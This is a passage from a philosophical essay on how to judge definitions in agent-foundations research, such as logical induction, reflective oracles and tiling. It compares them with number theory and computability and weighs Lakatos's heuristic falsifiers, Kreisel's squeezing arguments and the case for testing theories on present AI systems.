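It is therefore reasonable to treat the ten properties as evidence of unification, but they overlap, so the evidence is weaker than a count of ten suggests. A reasoner that gives some probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list will not rule out any unrefuted sentence, so uniform non-dogmatism implies ordinary non-dogmatism. Calibration and the matching of statistical patterns are also closely related.

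In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. We trust the second person's prediction of the last toss much more, because 99 correct predictions would be an extraordinary fluke without a reliable method. Similarly, when a criterion succeeds on properties that nobody built in, we have some reason to expect it to do well on properties nobody has yet examined. For logical induction, this applies to long-run beliefs, such as the stable price of a sentence about its own price, but not to beliefs on a particular day, about which the criterion guarantees almost nothing.

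### Objections to counting consequences

A definition's consequences can be new to us even though the definition contains them from the start. Gottlob Frege, answering a similar worry in 1884, wrote that they are contained as a plant is in its seed, not as beams are in a house. In physics, likewise, given the sun's mass and Mercury's orbit, general relativity implied the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's perihelion before Einstein calculated it.

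The philosopher Roger White's account of prediction gives a better reply. A proof is enough to explain why a definition implies a theorem, but we still need to explain why the researchers picked a definition with that consequence. If they aimed at the consequence, that explains their choice. Otherwise, a good explanation may be that their general approach was sound. This reply works only when the consequence is desirable by some independent standard. Every definition has countless unplanned consequences, and some of them, such as a theorem about a logical inductor's behaviour on day 23, could be worthless.

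Another objection is that surprise is a fact about people. Critch's colleagues were wrong about FairBot, but someone who knew Löb's theorem well might have seen the answer at once. Jarrett Leplin makes the related complaint that a theorist's hopes and intentions don't affect how well the evidence supports a theory. This is a good objection to counting surprise, but not to use-novelty as Worrall understands it, which depends on whether one can reach the theory without the fact. Experts' wrong guesses are still evidence that they had not built the answer in.

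Researchers often leave few records of what they intended. Garrabrant and colleagues published their list together with their solution, so outsiders can't tell which desiderata guided the search. Alan Musgrave raised a more fundamental objection. Two scientists could reach the same theory, one using a certain fact and the other not, and it would be absurd if the fact supported the theory for only one of them. Worrall's reply is to look at the theory's content instead of how its author reached it. The check on a definition's clauses does this, and it requires only the definition and an understanding of what each clause is for.

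The check can miss selection, however. Suppose researchers tried a hundred elegant criteria and published the only one that gave good odds on the digits of π. They would have added no clause to get those odds, but they would still have chosen the criterion because of them. The same problem occurs in statistics. One study compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A proved theorem can't be a fluke in that sense, however many failures came before it. But selection weakens the inference from the properties already proved to properties nobody has examined. Researchers could make that inference safer by publishing the definitions they gave up on.

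Finally, a definition may deserve more credit for meeting requirements it was designed to meet. Deborah Mayo argues that a hypothesis should be judged by whether it has passed a *severe* test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. In her example, she calculates her class's average test score from the students' scores. The resulting "hypothesis" about the average is bound to fit the scores, but it could hardly fit them and be false. By this standard, meeting a requirement can be good evidence for a definition designed to meet it, as long as a mistaken definition would probably have failed.

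Some lists of desiderata are demanding, as Sawin and Demski's impossibility proof and the unfinished search for a heuristic estimator show. When someone constructs an object that meets a demanding list, we learn that the requirements are compatible. That is a discovery even if every requirement was built in, because the list alone did not reveal it. But Mayo's average has an advantage over most definitions because everyone agrees on what an average is, so a figure that fits the scores must be right. A definition of good reasoning could meet every requirement on a list and still be wrong if the list left out something important.

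## Fruitful and natural definitions

Even when several definitions meet the same requirements, mathematicians will call one right and the others artificial. Tappenden observes in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* that mathematicians often make it a goal of research to find the "proper" definition, and regard finding it as a significant advance in knowledge. If these judgements are more than taste, researchers can use them to assess a definition without relying on anyone's list of desiderata.

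### The Legendre symbol

Tappenden's main example comes from number theory. Given two different odd primes, p and q, we can ask two questions that seem unrelated. Does some square leave the same remainder as p when divided by q? And does some square leave the same remainder as q when divided by p? According to the law of quadratic reciprocity, which Euler conjectured from examples and Gauss later proved, the answers are the same unless p and q both leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case they are opposite.

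The primes 5 and 11 each leave the same remainder as a square when divided by the other, since 5 and 16 leave the same remainder when divided by 11, and 11 and 1 leave the same remainder when divided by 5. For 3 and 7, this holds in only one direction. When divided by 3, 7 leaves the same remainder as the square 1, but 3 doesn't leave the same remainder as any square when divided by 7, because squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4.

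The Legendre symbol (n/p) gives the law a single formula. Its value is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise, it is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p, and −1 if none does. The law then says that

(p/q) · (q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

With a slightly more general symbol, Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet cut the eight cases in Gauss's first proof to two.

Tappenden argues that whether the symbol is natural is itself a mathematical question, and that mathematicians have answered it. He is replying to the objection that the symbol is a trick, because it only moves the cases from the theorem into the definition. Anyone could "unify" milkshakes and the planet Saturn in the same way, by inventing a word that covers both.

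One piece of evidence is that the symbol of a product is the product of the symbols. For example, (3/7) and (5/7) are both −1, so (15/7) should be 1, and it is, because 15 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, and 1 is a square. A definition that combined unrelated cases would be unlikely to have this property.

The stronger evidence took much longer to find. Gauss and his successors looked for similar laws about cubes and higher powers, and the search ended when Emil Artin proved a very general law. The law centres on a function that Artin defined without the three cases, and that gives the Legendre symbol when applied to squares and ordinary whole numbers. Tappenden admits that one can always invent a more general function that includes a given one as a special case, and that most such functions are worthless. Artin's law is different because it explains why the two questions about p and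 q are connected, and because the work that led to it joined fields that had seemed to have little in common.

His other example is the prime number. At school, a prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. Among whole numbers, this is equivalent to another property: whenever a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. The two properties come apart if we also allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. There,

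6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

The number 2 still has no factors except ±1 and ±2, but it divides the product on the right without dividing either factor. Number theorists now use "prime" for the second property, that a number dividing a product must divide at least one of its factors, because the most important facts about primes turned out to depend on it.

Tappenden calls a definition fruitful if it has significant consequences, and a consequence can be significant because it helps answer a "why" question. He answers the possible objection that fruitfulness is only convenience by saying that the same objection would apply to every classification in physics or biology. Corfield asks whether natural concepts in mathematics depend on changing human interests. They probably do to some extent, since interests affect which questions people ask, but interests don't affect whether Artin's function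 gives the Legendre symbol.

### Carnap's demands

Tappenden's examples start from concepts that were already mathematical, whereas researchers in agent foundations start from informal ones such as trust and belief. Carnap, whose work on confirmation Lakatos criticised, had a general account of this step. He called it *explication*, the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* sets out his four demands:

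- **Similarity.** The new concept should preserve many of the intended uses of the old one, but it needn't preserve all of them. Biologists were right to stop counting whales as fish.
- **Exactness.** It should belong to a clear and precise language.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should help people to state general laws or connect the subject with established theories.
- **Simplicity.** Among concepts that do equally well on the other demands, the simplest is best.

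Carnap's explication of confirmation shows what exactness can achieve. In 1945 Carl Hempel pointed out that some seemingly obvious principles about evidence lead to an absurd result.

1. Any statement E confirms itself.
2. If E confirms a statement, it also confirms a stronger statement that implies it. So E confirms "E and H", whatever H is.
3. If E confirms a statement, it also confirms whatever follows from it. So E confirms H.

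Every statement would then confirm every other. Carnap distinguished two meanings of "confirm". Evidence may put a hypothesis's probability above some threshold, or it may make the hypothesis more probable than before. Step 2 works only in the second sense and step 3 only in the first, so the argument fails.

Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that vague language had often created the problem in the first place. He also didn't think a concept has one correct explication, so one can only ask which candidate serves a given purpose better.

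Definitions in agent foundations are almost automatically exact. They differ a little more in simplicity, and most in fruitfulness. In simplicity, for example, the logical induction criterion takes one sentence to state once the reader knows what a trader is, whereas the third theorem about self-trust by Demski and colleagues needs several named assumptions.

### Four signs in the history of computability

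"Fruitful" is a vague word, but the concept of a computable function suggests four signs of fruitfulness that people can check.

The best-known evidence that the definition of computability is natural is that several people reached it independently. In the 1930s Alonzo Church defined computable functions by rules for rewriting expressions, Gödel by systems of equations, following a suggestion of Jacques Herbrand, and Turing by machines. By 1937 Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that all three definitions pick out the same functions. The definitions look so different that their agreement is unlikely to be due to a quirk of one formalism.

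Small changes to a Turing machine, such as adding a second tape or enlarging its alphabet, also don't change which functions it can compute, though they may make it run faster.

Mathematicians then used the concept of computability to settle questions in other fields. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can do this. Such a proof was impossible in 1900 because nobody had yet defined what a program can do.

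Finally, the concept made some proofs shorter and more explanatory. Suppose a program can list the axioms of a sound theory, and the theory can settle, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. Then we could find out whether any given program stops by searching the theory's proofs until one gave the answer. Turing showed that no general method for this exists, so the theory must leave some such question open. This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument also shows why adding more axioms won't help, as long as a program can still list them.

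These signs don't establish that the definition captured the informal idea of following a procedure, but they do show that it was worth having.

### The signs in the three cases

The definition of a logical inductor does best at yielding explanatory proofs. Before 2016, researchers had looked for separate ways to obtain some of the properties that now follow from one kind of argument about traders.

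They do worse on independent discovery, since nobody seems to have reached an equivalent criterion by another route. The most similar concept is the *boundedly rational inductive agent*, which makes decisions by auctioning them to competing traders. It is not equivalent because it deals with choices rather than mathematical beliefs, and Demski helped invent it, so it was not an independent discovery either.

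The evidence on stability is mixed. A different time limit for traders gives a different class of markets, although the theorems keep much the same form. Computability is more robust, because changing the machine leaves the class of computable functions unchanged. Logical induction has had a modest success in other fields, by MIRI's own account. *2017 in review* (2018) reports that its tools are useful for predicting ordinary sequences that have nothing to do with logic.

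Reflective oracles have the best record of producing results in other fields, because they led to a solution of the grain of truth problem in economics. Christiano and Taylor had worked out an idea similar to Fallenstein's, but this is only weak evidence of independent discovery, since all three belonged to the same small circle.

As with the definition of prime numbers, a wider setting showed which of two workable versions was better. Wyeth and colleagues returned to single cutoffs only when they extended the oracle to more than two actions.

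Unlike the definition of computability, this one doesn't pick out a single thing, since many different oracles satisfy it. It also doesn't shorten the proof that equilibria exist by much, because that proof needs a similar fixed-point theorem either way.

**Tiling** has none of the four signs so far. Its formal versions describe different kinds of agent and aren't equivalent. Small changes greatly affect what agents in a chain of theories can rely on and what updateless agents have to assume. Cooperation between FairBots doesn't count as a result in another field, because it follows from Löb's theorem, not from any definition of tiling. The shortest proofs about self-trust are short mainly because they assume so much.

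MIRI reported "significant progress on the tiling problem" in 2017, but researchers still don't seem to have the right definition. That doesn't make the problem a bad one. Hilbert asked his question about equations more than thirty years before anyone had the concept needed to answer it.

### Outside appraisals and uptake

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, tried to find out how good this research was. With help from four technical advisers and eight outside academics, it reviewed five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Daniel Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

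The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about a theorem-proving program that reasons about itself. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

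This verdict doesn't cover much of the work that now looks strongest. None of the five results was about reflective oracles. One was logical induction, but no outside academic reviewed it because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. Taking its advisers' views together, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable. The review is evidence in favour of logical induction, but it comes from one anonymous reader.

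Later publications give a better idea of whether anyone has used the definitions. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) of the University of Warwick propose AI systems in which many simple programs trade with one another. They present logical induction as evidence that markets are a good model of reasoners with limited computing power, and they read its main result as a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis, roughly the claim that nobody can consistently beat the market. But their algorithms are based on older work on trading programs and would be the same if logical induction didn't exist.

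Meulemans and colleagues, a team of thirteen at Google and Google DeepMind, depend much more heavily on reflective oracles, which they call a "landmark mathematical construction". Without the oracle, they would have no proof that their universal agents can predict one another. This is the clearest case of a group outside MIRI using one of these definitions, though it is not completely independent, since Hutter belongs both to this team and to the group that corrected the grain of truth theorem.

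Levine wrote his survey in September 2026 to recruit mathematicians to AI safety. His section on logic and game theory introduces Löb's theorem, FairBot and logical induction, but not reflective oracles or tiling. The section ends with an open problem about the length of proofs in Löb's theorem. Logical induction has therefore reached a wider audience as an idea worth knowing, but not yet as a source of problems to solve.

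### Hindsight, fashion and relevance

The best evidence for a definition may arrive too late to be useful. Legendre introduced his symbol in 1798, but Artin didn't prove his general reciprocity law until 1927. Logical induction is only ten years old, so a shortage of results in other fields is weak evidence against it. Some evidence is available much sooner. Mathematicians could check in 1798 that the symbol of a product is the product of the symbols. Researchers can already test a newer definition by changing it slightly and seeing what happens to a theorem that uses it.

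Uptake can also reflect fashion or friendship. In a 2016 online discussion, *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, one critic noted that the people writing enthusiastically about logical induction were already close to MIRI. Neglect isn't a reliable guide either. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the work was good, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. In its reply to the reviews, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and suggested that the importance of the results might be hard to judge from the papers alone. That may be true, but it gives outsiders no reason to credit the work. A better test than praise or citations is whether someone else's proof would fail without the definition, and reflective oracles pass that test.

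Elegance doesn't show that a definition is relevant to AI risk either. Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's progress separately from the importance of the problems it worked on. Its advisers generally didn't think that solving those problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI, and they thought it especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. A definition could have all four signs and still be no use to anyone building or overseeing such a system, just as computability would have been good mathematics even if nobody had ever built a computer.

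### When proofs become cheap

In 2026 AI systems began to prove major theorems, and mathematicians have disagreed about how much these proofs contribute beyond their results. On May 20 OpenAI announced that a model had refuted Erdős's conjecture on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Four mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

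The tools already existed in algebraic number theory, which grew partly out of attempts to generalise quadratic reciprocity. So concepts that people developed to explain a fact about primes have now helped to solve a problem in plane geometry.

Other machine proofs have contributed less. One of OpenAI's models proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, some collection of loops covers every link exactly twice. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the proof combined known methods and needed surprisingly few new ideas. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects more "hard" problems to turn out to have easy solutions.

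The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is an extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the AI model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of computer-checked code. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must give people insight. That goes too far, since the code leaves no doubt that the theorem is true, but they are right that it doesn't yet provide the understanding mathematicians wanted.

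Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that the slowest stage of mathematical work comes after the proof, when mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". He thinks this is the stage AI can speed up least, because it requires broad agreement among mathematicians. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) reports his warning about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people make it a target. A count of theorems is an example of such a measure.

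History suggests that concepts can outlast the theorems that made them famous. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have largely forgotten Niels Henrik Abel's proof that no general formula in roots solves equations of the fifth degree, while Galois's concepts transformed algebra. People may not remain the only source of good concepts. The essay reports that Jacob Tsimerman predicted in a July 2026 lecture that AI would also propose "insightful definitions" within a few years. He joined OpenAI soon afterwards, so he has an interest in the prediction, but he had also just won the Fields Medal.

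When proofs are easy to produce, it is less impressive that a definition in agent foundations meets requirements stated in advance. A program could try a thousand definitions and report only the one that passes. Researchers then need other reasons to justify their choice of definition, such as consequences they did not anticipate or signs that it is natural.

Some of those signs also become easier to check when machines can produce proofs with little effort. Researchers could ask a machine whether every market with the ten properties of a logical inductor is one, or whether logical inductors would still exist under some condition weaker than continuity. Proving that the ten properties are sufficient would do for logical induction roughly what Woodin's theorem did for determinacy.

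## Whether the theorems capture the informal problems

Lakatos thought that a formal proof is completely reliable, but that it is less certain what the proof is reliable about. He made this point in *What does a mathematical proof prove?* (1978), a posthumous paper that sorts proofs into three kinds.

- A *pre-formal* proof is an argument about objects that nobody has yet axiomatised. Cauchy's thought experiment with a rubber polyhedron is an example.
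- A *formal* proof is a list of sentences that a program can check line by line.
- A *post-formal* proof is an ordinary argument about a formal theory.

Currie quotes Lakatos as comparing the common assumption that a pre-formal proof is a formal proof with gaps to treating a child as a miniature grown-up. A mathematician can fill the gaps in a sketch of a formal proof, but Cauchy had no agreed axioms about polyhedra from which to fill gaps in his proof.

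Work on self-trust includes all three of Lakatos's kinds of proof. The argument that a sound reasoner can approve an equally capable copy is pre-formal, because "reasoner" and "approve" have no exact meaning in it. Löb's theorem has a post-formal proof, and the Lean proofs by Duclaux and colleagues are formal. Checking a formal proof can reveal a mistake in the reasoning, but not a mistake in translating an informal idea into a definition.

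### Heuristic falsifiers

Lakatos suggested a way to detect when a formal theory mistranslates the informal theory it is meant to capture. He called an established result of the informal theory a *heuristic falsifier* if a theorem of the formal theory contradicts it. In that case the formal theory is the wrong formalisation, even if it is consistent and its proofs are correct.

His example is a theory of arithmetic that proves of each whole number separately that it lacks some property, and also proves that some number has the property. Such a theory can be consistent, but the two claims can't both be true of the whole numbers. Logicians call it *ω-inconsistent*. The theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 chain have this fault, as the procrastination paradox about the button showed.

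Agent foundations has few established informal results but many desiderata, which describe what a good reasoner or agent would do. So a proof that a formal theory violates a desideratum might serve as a heuristic falsifier.

Gaifman inductivity, a requirement about general claims, is a good test of this proposal because logical inductors fail it. If every violated desideratum were a falsifier, logical induction would be a wrong formalisation, even though any method must give up Gaifman inductivity, computability or coherence in the limit.

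Lakatos saw that the informal ideas can be at fault. Currie quotes his remark that, according to some, nobody can speak of set-theoretic facts any more because paradoxes have destroyed naive set theory. So violating a desideratum counts against a formalisation only if we have better reason to keep the desideratum than whatever conflicts with it. The verdict on the button meets this condition. It conflicts with the wish for an endless chain of agents that each prove the next one's theory sound, but hardly anyone would satisfy that wish if it meant never pressing the button.

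Lakatos called a theory *quasi-empirical* if falsity flows back from its consequences to its axioms, whether or not the consequences are about anything observable. Teun Koetsier objected that Lakatos failed to identify what corresponds to observations in mathematics. Shaffer (2015) replies in *Lakatos’ Quasi-empiricism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* that imaginary objects play this role, and that Lakatos had already shown this with his polyhedra. This answer suits agent foundations because the agents that take turns guarding the button are also imaginary.

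According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Lakatos held in 1967 that the consequences of mathematical axioms can refute them but never support them. On that view, a formalisation that survived every thought experiment would still be a guess. The history of computability suggests that researchers can sometimes do better than guess.

### Turing's analysis

The Church–Turing thesis states that a person can calculate a function of whole numbers by following instructions if and only if a Turing machine can compute it. Nearly all mathematicians accept it. Several definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent, but that was not enough to convince Gödel. In 1934 he dismissed Church's definition as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and Turing's 1936 paper convinced him.

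Turing began with a person who calculates with pencil and paper, which is what "computer" meant at the time. He asked what such a person can do in a single step.

1. The person writes symbols in squares on the paper. There are only finitely many different symbols, because otherwise some would be too alike to tell apart.
2. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether two very long rows of 9s have the same length.
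3. The next step depends only on the symbols in view and the person's state of mind. Only finitely many states of mind matter, for much the same reason that there are only finitely many symbols.
4. Every step breaks down into simple ones, which change a single symbol or move the person's attention to a square nearby.
5. A machine with a finite table of instructions can imitate these simple steps. So a Turing machine can compute whatever the person can calculate.

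A critic can question each of Turing's premises separately. Turing ran no experiments, but the premises are about limits familiar to anyone who has done a long calculation by hand.

Rescorla (2016), in *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but denies that Turing explained what computability is. Turing machines work on symbols, so to know which function a machine computes, we need to know which symbols stand for which numbers. That correspondence has to be computable. Suppose we wrote each number in ordinary digits and added a star whenever the program with that number eventually stops. A trivial machine could then solve the halting problem by looking for the star. We need the idea of computability to forbid this notation, so the explanation is circular.

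This is a good objection to Turing's work as a definition from scratch, but it doesn't show that Turing picked out the wrong functions. A definition of trust or good reasoning that picked out the right cases would already be a great success.

### Squeezing arguments

In 1967 the logician Georg Kreisel showed that one can sometimes prove that a formal definition matches an informal idea. Dean and Kurokawa (2021) examine his approach, which he called "informal rigour", at length in *On the methodology of informal rigour*. His example was logical validity. Informally, a formula is valid if it is true whatever objects there are and whatever its non-logical terms mean. The textbook definition considers only collections of objects that form a set. The collection of all sets is not itself a set, so a formula could conceivably be true of every set of objects but false of that collection.

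Kreisel ruled this out for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some".

1. If a formula has a proof in the usual system of rules, it is informally valid. We can see this by checking the rules one at a time.
2. If a formula is informally valid, it is valid in the textbook sense, since the textbook considers only some of the cases.
3. If a formula is valid in the textbook sense, it has a proof. Gödel proved this in his completeness theorem, published in 1930.

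One formal condition is sufficient for validity in the informal sense, the other is necessary for it, and a theorem shows that the two conditions coincide. The informal idea therefore applies to exactly the same formulas as the two formal ones. We have to accept the first two claims, but we don't have to define the informal idea.

A similar argument works for computability. A person with enough time and paper can calculate anything a Turing machine can compute. In 1958, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii described a very general kind of machine whose memory is a network that it can extend and rearrange, changing only a limited part at each step. Such a machine seems able to compute anything a person can calculate step by step. Turing machines can compute everything these machines can, so people and Turing machines seem able to compute the same things.

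Critics can still dispute the second judgement, for example by pointing to algorithms that interact with their surroundings. The argument covers only step-by-step calculation from a fixed input, which limits its use for modelling agents.

### Open-ended concepts

In a series of papers that includes *Proving Things About the Informal* (2015), the philosopher Stewart Shapiro asks how an exact definition could match a vague idea. Drawing on Lakatos, he argues that the idea of computability was open-ended until mathematicians sharpened it in the 1930s.

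Philosophers say a word has *open texture* if new cases can arise that its past use doesn't settle. When Lhuilier thought of the hollow cube, the past use of "polyhedron" didn't settle whether it was one. Before 1936, the use of "computable" left similar questions open, such as whether a calculation counts if it would take longer than the universe will last, and whether the person calculating may use ingenuity or toss coins. Turing partly discovered and partly decided the answers.

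They weren't arbitrary, because his definition kept all the clear cases. An earlier candidate, primitive recursion, did not keep them all. The *primitive recursive* functions are those one can build from very simple functions by repetition, with the number of repetitions fixed in advance. They include nearly every function people ordinarily calculate. But in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that grows faster than all of them, although anyone can calculate its values by following a short list of rules. Ackermann's function would have been a heuristic falsifier for anyone who had identified computability with primitive recursion.

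*Open Texture and Mathematics* (Shapiro and Roberts 2021) connects the ability of mathematics to resist open texture with its demand for rigorous proof. The concepts of trust and good reasoning have rarely been held to that demand, so they are probably still open-textured. If so, it may be too early to ask whether a definition captures exactly what people mean by trust, but we can already ask whether it gets the clear cases right.

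### Trust without proof

A squeezing argument for trust would need a sufficient condition for trust and a necessary one. A proof, in a sound theory, that building the successor achieves the goal is surely sufficient. The 2013 model also treats such a proof as necessary, which is much harder to defend because people often rely on colleagues whose work they can't check.

Some critics conclude that the obstacle isn't real. In one online debate, a critic accepted Löb's theorem and the 2013 proofs but denied that they were relevant to trust. The critic argued that anyone who reasons in a theory assumes that its theorems are true of the world, without proving this inside the theory. An agent can make the same assumption when someone else supplies the proof, so it can rely on a colleague as much as on itself. In the critic's view, a definition under which an agent can't trust itself is a bad definition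 of trust.

A defender of the obstacle replied that if an assumption affects what an agent does, it is part of the agent's reasoning. An agent that takes its theory's soundness for granted is therefore reasoning in a stronger theory, and faces the same obstacle there. The defender understood trust as a willingness to leave critical tasks to someone, and held that if agents that reason by proof can't do this, the problem is with the agents rather than the definition.

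The critic answered that the successor's other assumptions don't matter because it acts only on proofs in the original theory, and that whether it will act as promised is a separate problem. But, as the defender pointed out, a parent that follows the same rule must prove in the original theory that delegating is safe, and this runs into the same obstacle. The defender later admitted insisting too stubbornly on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

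Both sides in effect accepted the same heuristic falsifier, which is that a competent reasoner can rely on itself and the agent in the 2013 model can't. They disagreed about whether to change the definition of trust or the design of the agent. The defender had the stronger argument, because a new definition of trust doesn't enable an agent to do anything it couldn't do before. The critic never gave a formal design for an agent that could delegate. Weaver's rule about assertible sentences is closer to what the critic needed, since it changes what an agent may act on.

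### Players without a common oracle

Wyeth and colleagues proved that players who share a reflective oracle learn to predict one another. Real players have no oracle, and they may disagree about the borderline questions it settles.

Some of the theorem's unrealistic assumptions are fairly harmless. For instance, a player could meet the requirement of computable payoffs by rounding its payoffs to ten decimal places, with almost no loss. There is no similar workaround for the shared oracle.

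It is less clear that this makes the formalisation wrong. The informal conjecture was that rational players can learn to predict each other just by playing, and Foster and Young proved that in some games they almost never can. The conjecture may be false unless players share some background. In that case, the shared oracle is a crude model of something real players need, such as a common language or culture. A theorem about players whose oracles disagree on a few questions would help decide this, and the model would be much more believable if those disagreements only slightly weakened the result.

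### Reasoners with little time

Logical induction was meant for reasoners who lack the time to work out an answer, but its criterion constrains only their long-run behavior. A logical inductor can reason badly for a thousand days and still meet it. Meeting the criterion is therefore not sufficient for reasoning well with little time, so any squeezing argument, which would have to show that the criterion is both necessary and sufficient, fails on sufficiency.

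The definition of computability has a similar fault. A function counts as computable even if every program for it would take billions of years to run. Mathematicians kept the definition and added complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a calculation needs.

The most famous results about computability are negative. If no Turing machine can solve a problem, no real computer can either, since a real computer has less time and memory. The main theorems about logical inductors are positive, and a reasoner with less time may not have the properties they guarantee. The convergence theorem for players with an oracle is also positive, so it may not hold for players without one.

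The Löbian obstacle is a negative result, so it does carry over to slower agents of the same kind, but not to agents that act on something other than proof, which include every person and every AI system in use. The 2013 model is therefore useful as a reliable warning about a kind of agent that nobody has built, while logical induction is useful as a description of what good reasoning would eventually look like, though it doesn't specify how long reaching that point would take.

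### The dispute about experiments

In *Agent foundations* (August 2025), Altair gives his reasons for running no experiments. He argues that the agents he wants to understand don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, and that current AI models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He also thinks researchers already have the information they need and only lack an understanding of it, so an experiment would be a formality.

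Altair's model is computability theory. He writes that Archimedes couldn't have discovered it because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked it out without knowing anything about transistors. Similarly, theorists learned a great deal about quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

Altair adds that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. This is historically doubtful, because Turing's 1936 paper was about Hilbert's problem of finding a mechanical method to decide whether any given formula of logic is valid. Turing therefore had a precise question from outside his own theory. He also had many clear examples of people calculating. Agent foundations has many examples of agents but fewer precise questions from outside the field.

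In a long reply to *Agent foundations*, an anonymous reader argues mainly that only experiments can show whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything real. We remember the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't, as von Neumann's warning would suggest. Computation may also be unusual in how neatly it can be formalised. The reader quotes Richard Ngo, who said that people were right to look for simple laws of planetary motion, but that sociologists who looked for simple laws of happiness might spend a long time on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions.

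Another reader, aysja, replied that many basic scientific concepts came from thought rather than experiment. The examples include Einstein's work on simultaneity, Leo Szilard's analysis of a demon that seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genetic material is an irregular crystal. Most experiments are forgotten too, so counting failures doesn't show that thinking is the worse method. The first reader responded that these ideas succeeded only because scientists later tested them. Somebody who can't imagine a relevant experiment has "precisely zero means" of discovering that a theory is inappropriate.

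That last claim is too strong. Galileo needed no measurement to argue against the view that heavier bodies fall faster. On that view, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone because it weighs more. The button example counts against the 2013 chain of theories in much the same way. Researchers can look for something that meets a definition but is clearly not what they had in mind, such as the thousand bad days for logical induction. They can also check whether a small change in the assumptions makes a theorem fail.

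But these methods work only where people already have firm judgements. Galileo's argument doesn't show how fast stones fall, and a thought experiment can't show how closely an actual AI system resembles the agents in a theorem. The anonymous reader is right that this is an empirical question. If actual systems hardly resemble those agents, a correct formalisation of ideal agency may be of little use for AI safety.

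### Present AI systems as test cases

The anonymous reader suggested people and current AI models as test cases. Altair's objection that AI models aren't agents in the relevant sense has become harder to defend, since many of them now carry out long tasks by themselves.

Some assumptions in the theorems are specific enough to test. Demski and colleagues' third theorem assumes that an agent expects its own later choice to be worth at least as much as it estimates the best option to be worth, even before it knows which option is best. Researchers could ask a model how well it expects to do on a problem, then let it compare the options and choose. If its first estimate were regularly lower than the value it later gave to its chosen option, the assumption would be false of that model.

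The shared oracle could also be tested. Two copies of one AI model probably agree on more borderline questions than two strangers do. If copies learned to predict each other in simple games, and similar models trained separately did not, that would be some evidence that the oracle represents something real.

Logical induction is harder to test because it is a standard for good reasoning rather than a description of how anyone reasons. If an AI model gave a sentence and its negation probabilities that added up to 1.2, that would only show that the model reasons badly. A more informative experiment would test which properties go with useful probabilities under a deadline. If models with useful probabilities often lacked a property on Garrabrant and colleagues' list, or shared one that isn't on it, researchers would have reason to revise the list.

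Altair could reply that results about present models may not hold for much more powerful ones, which is a fair reason for caution about any single result. But if researchers can't say how capable a system must be before their theory applies to it, they also won't be able to say whether it applies to more powerful systems when those arrive.
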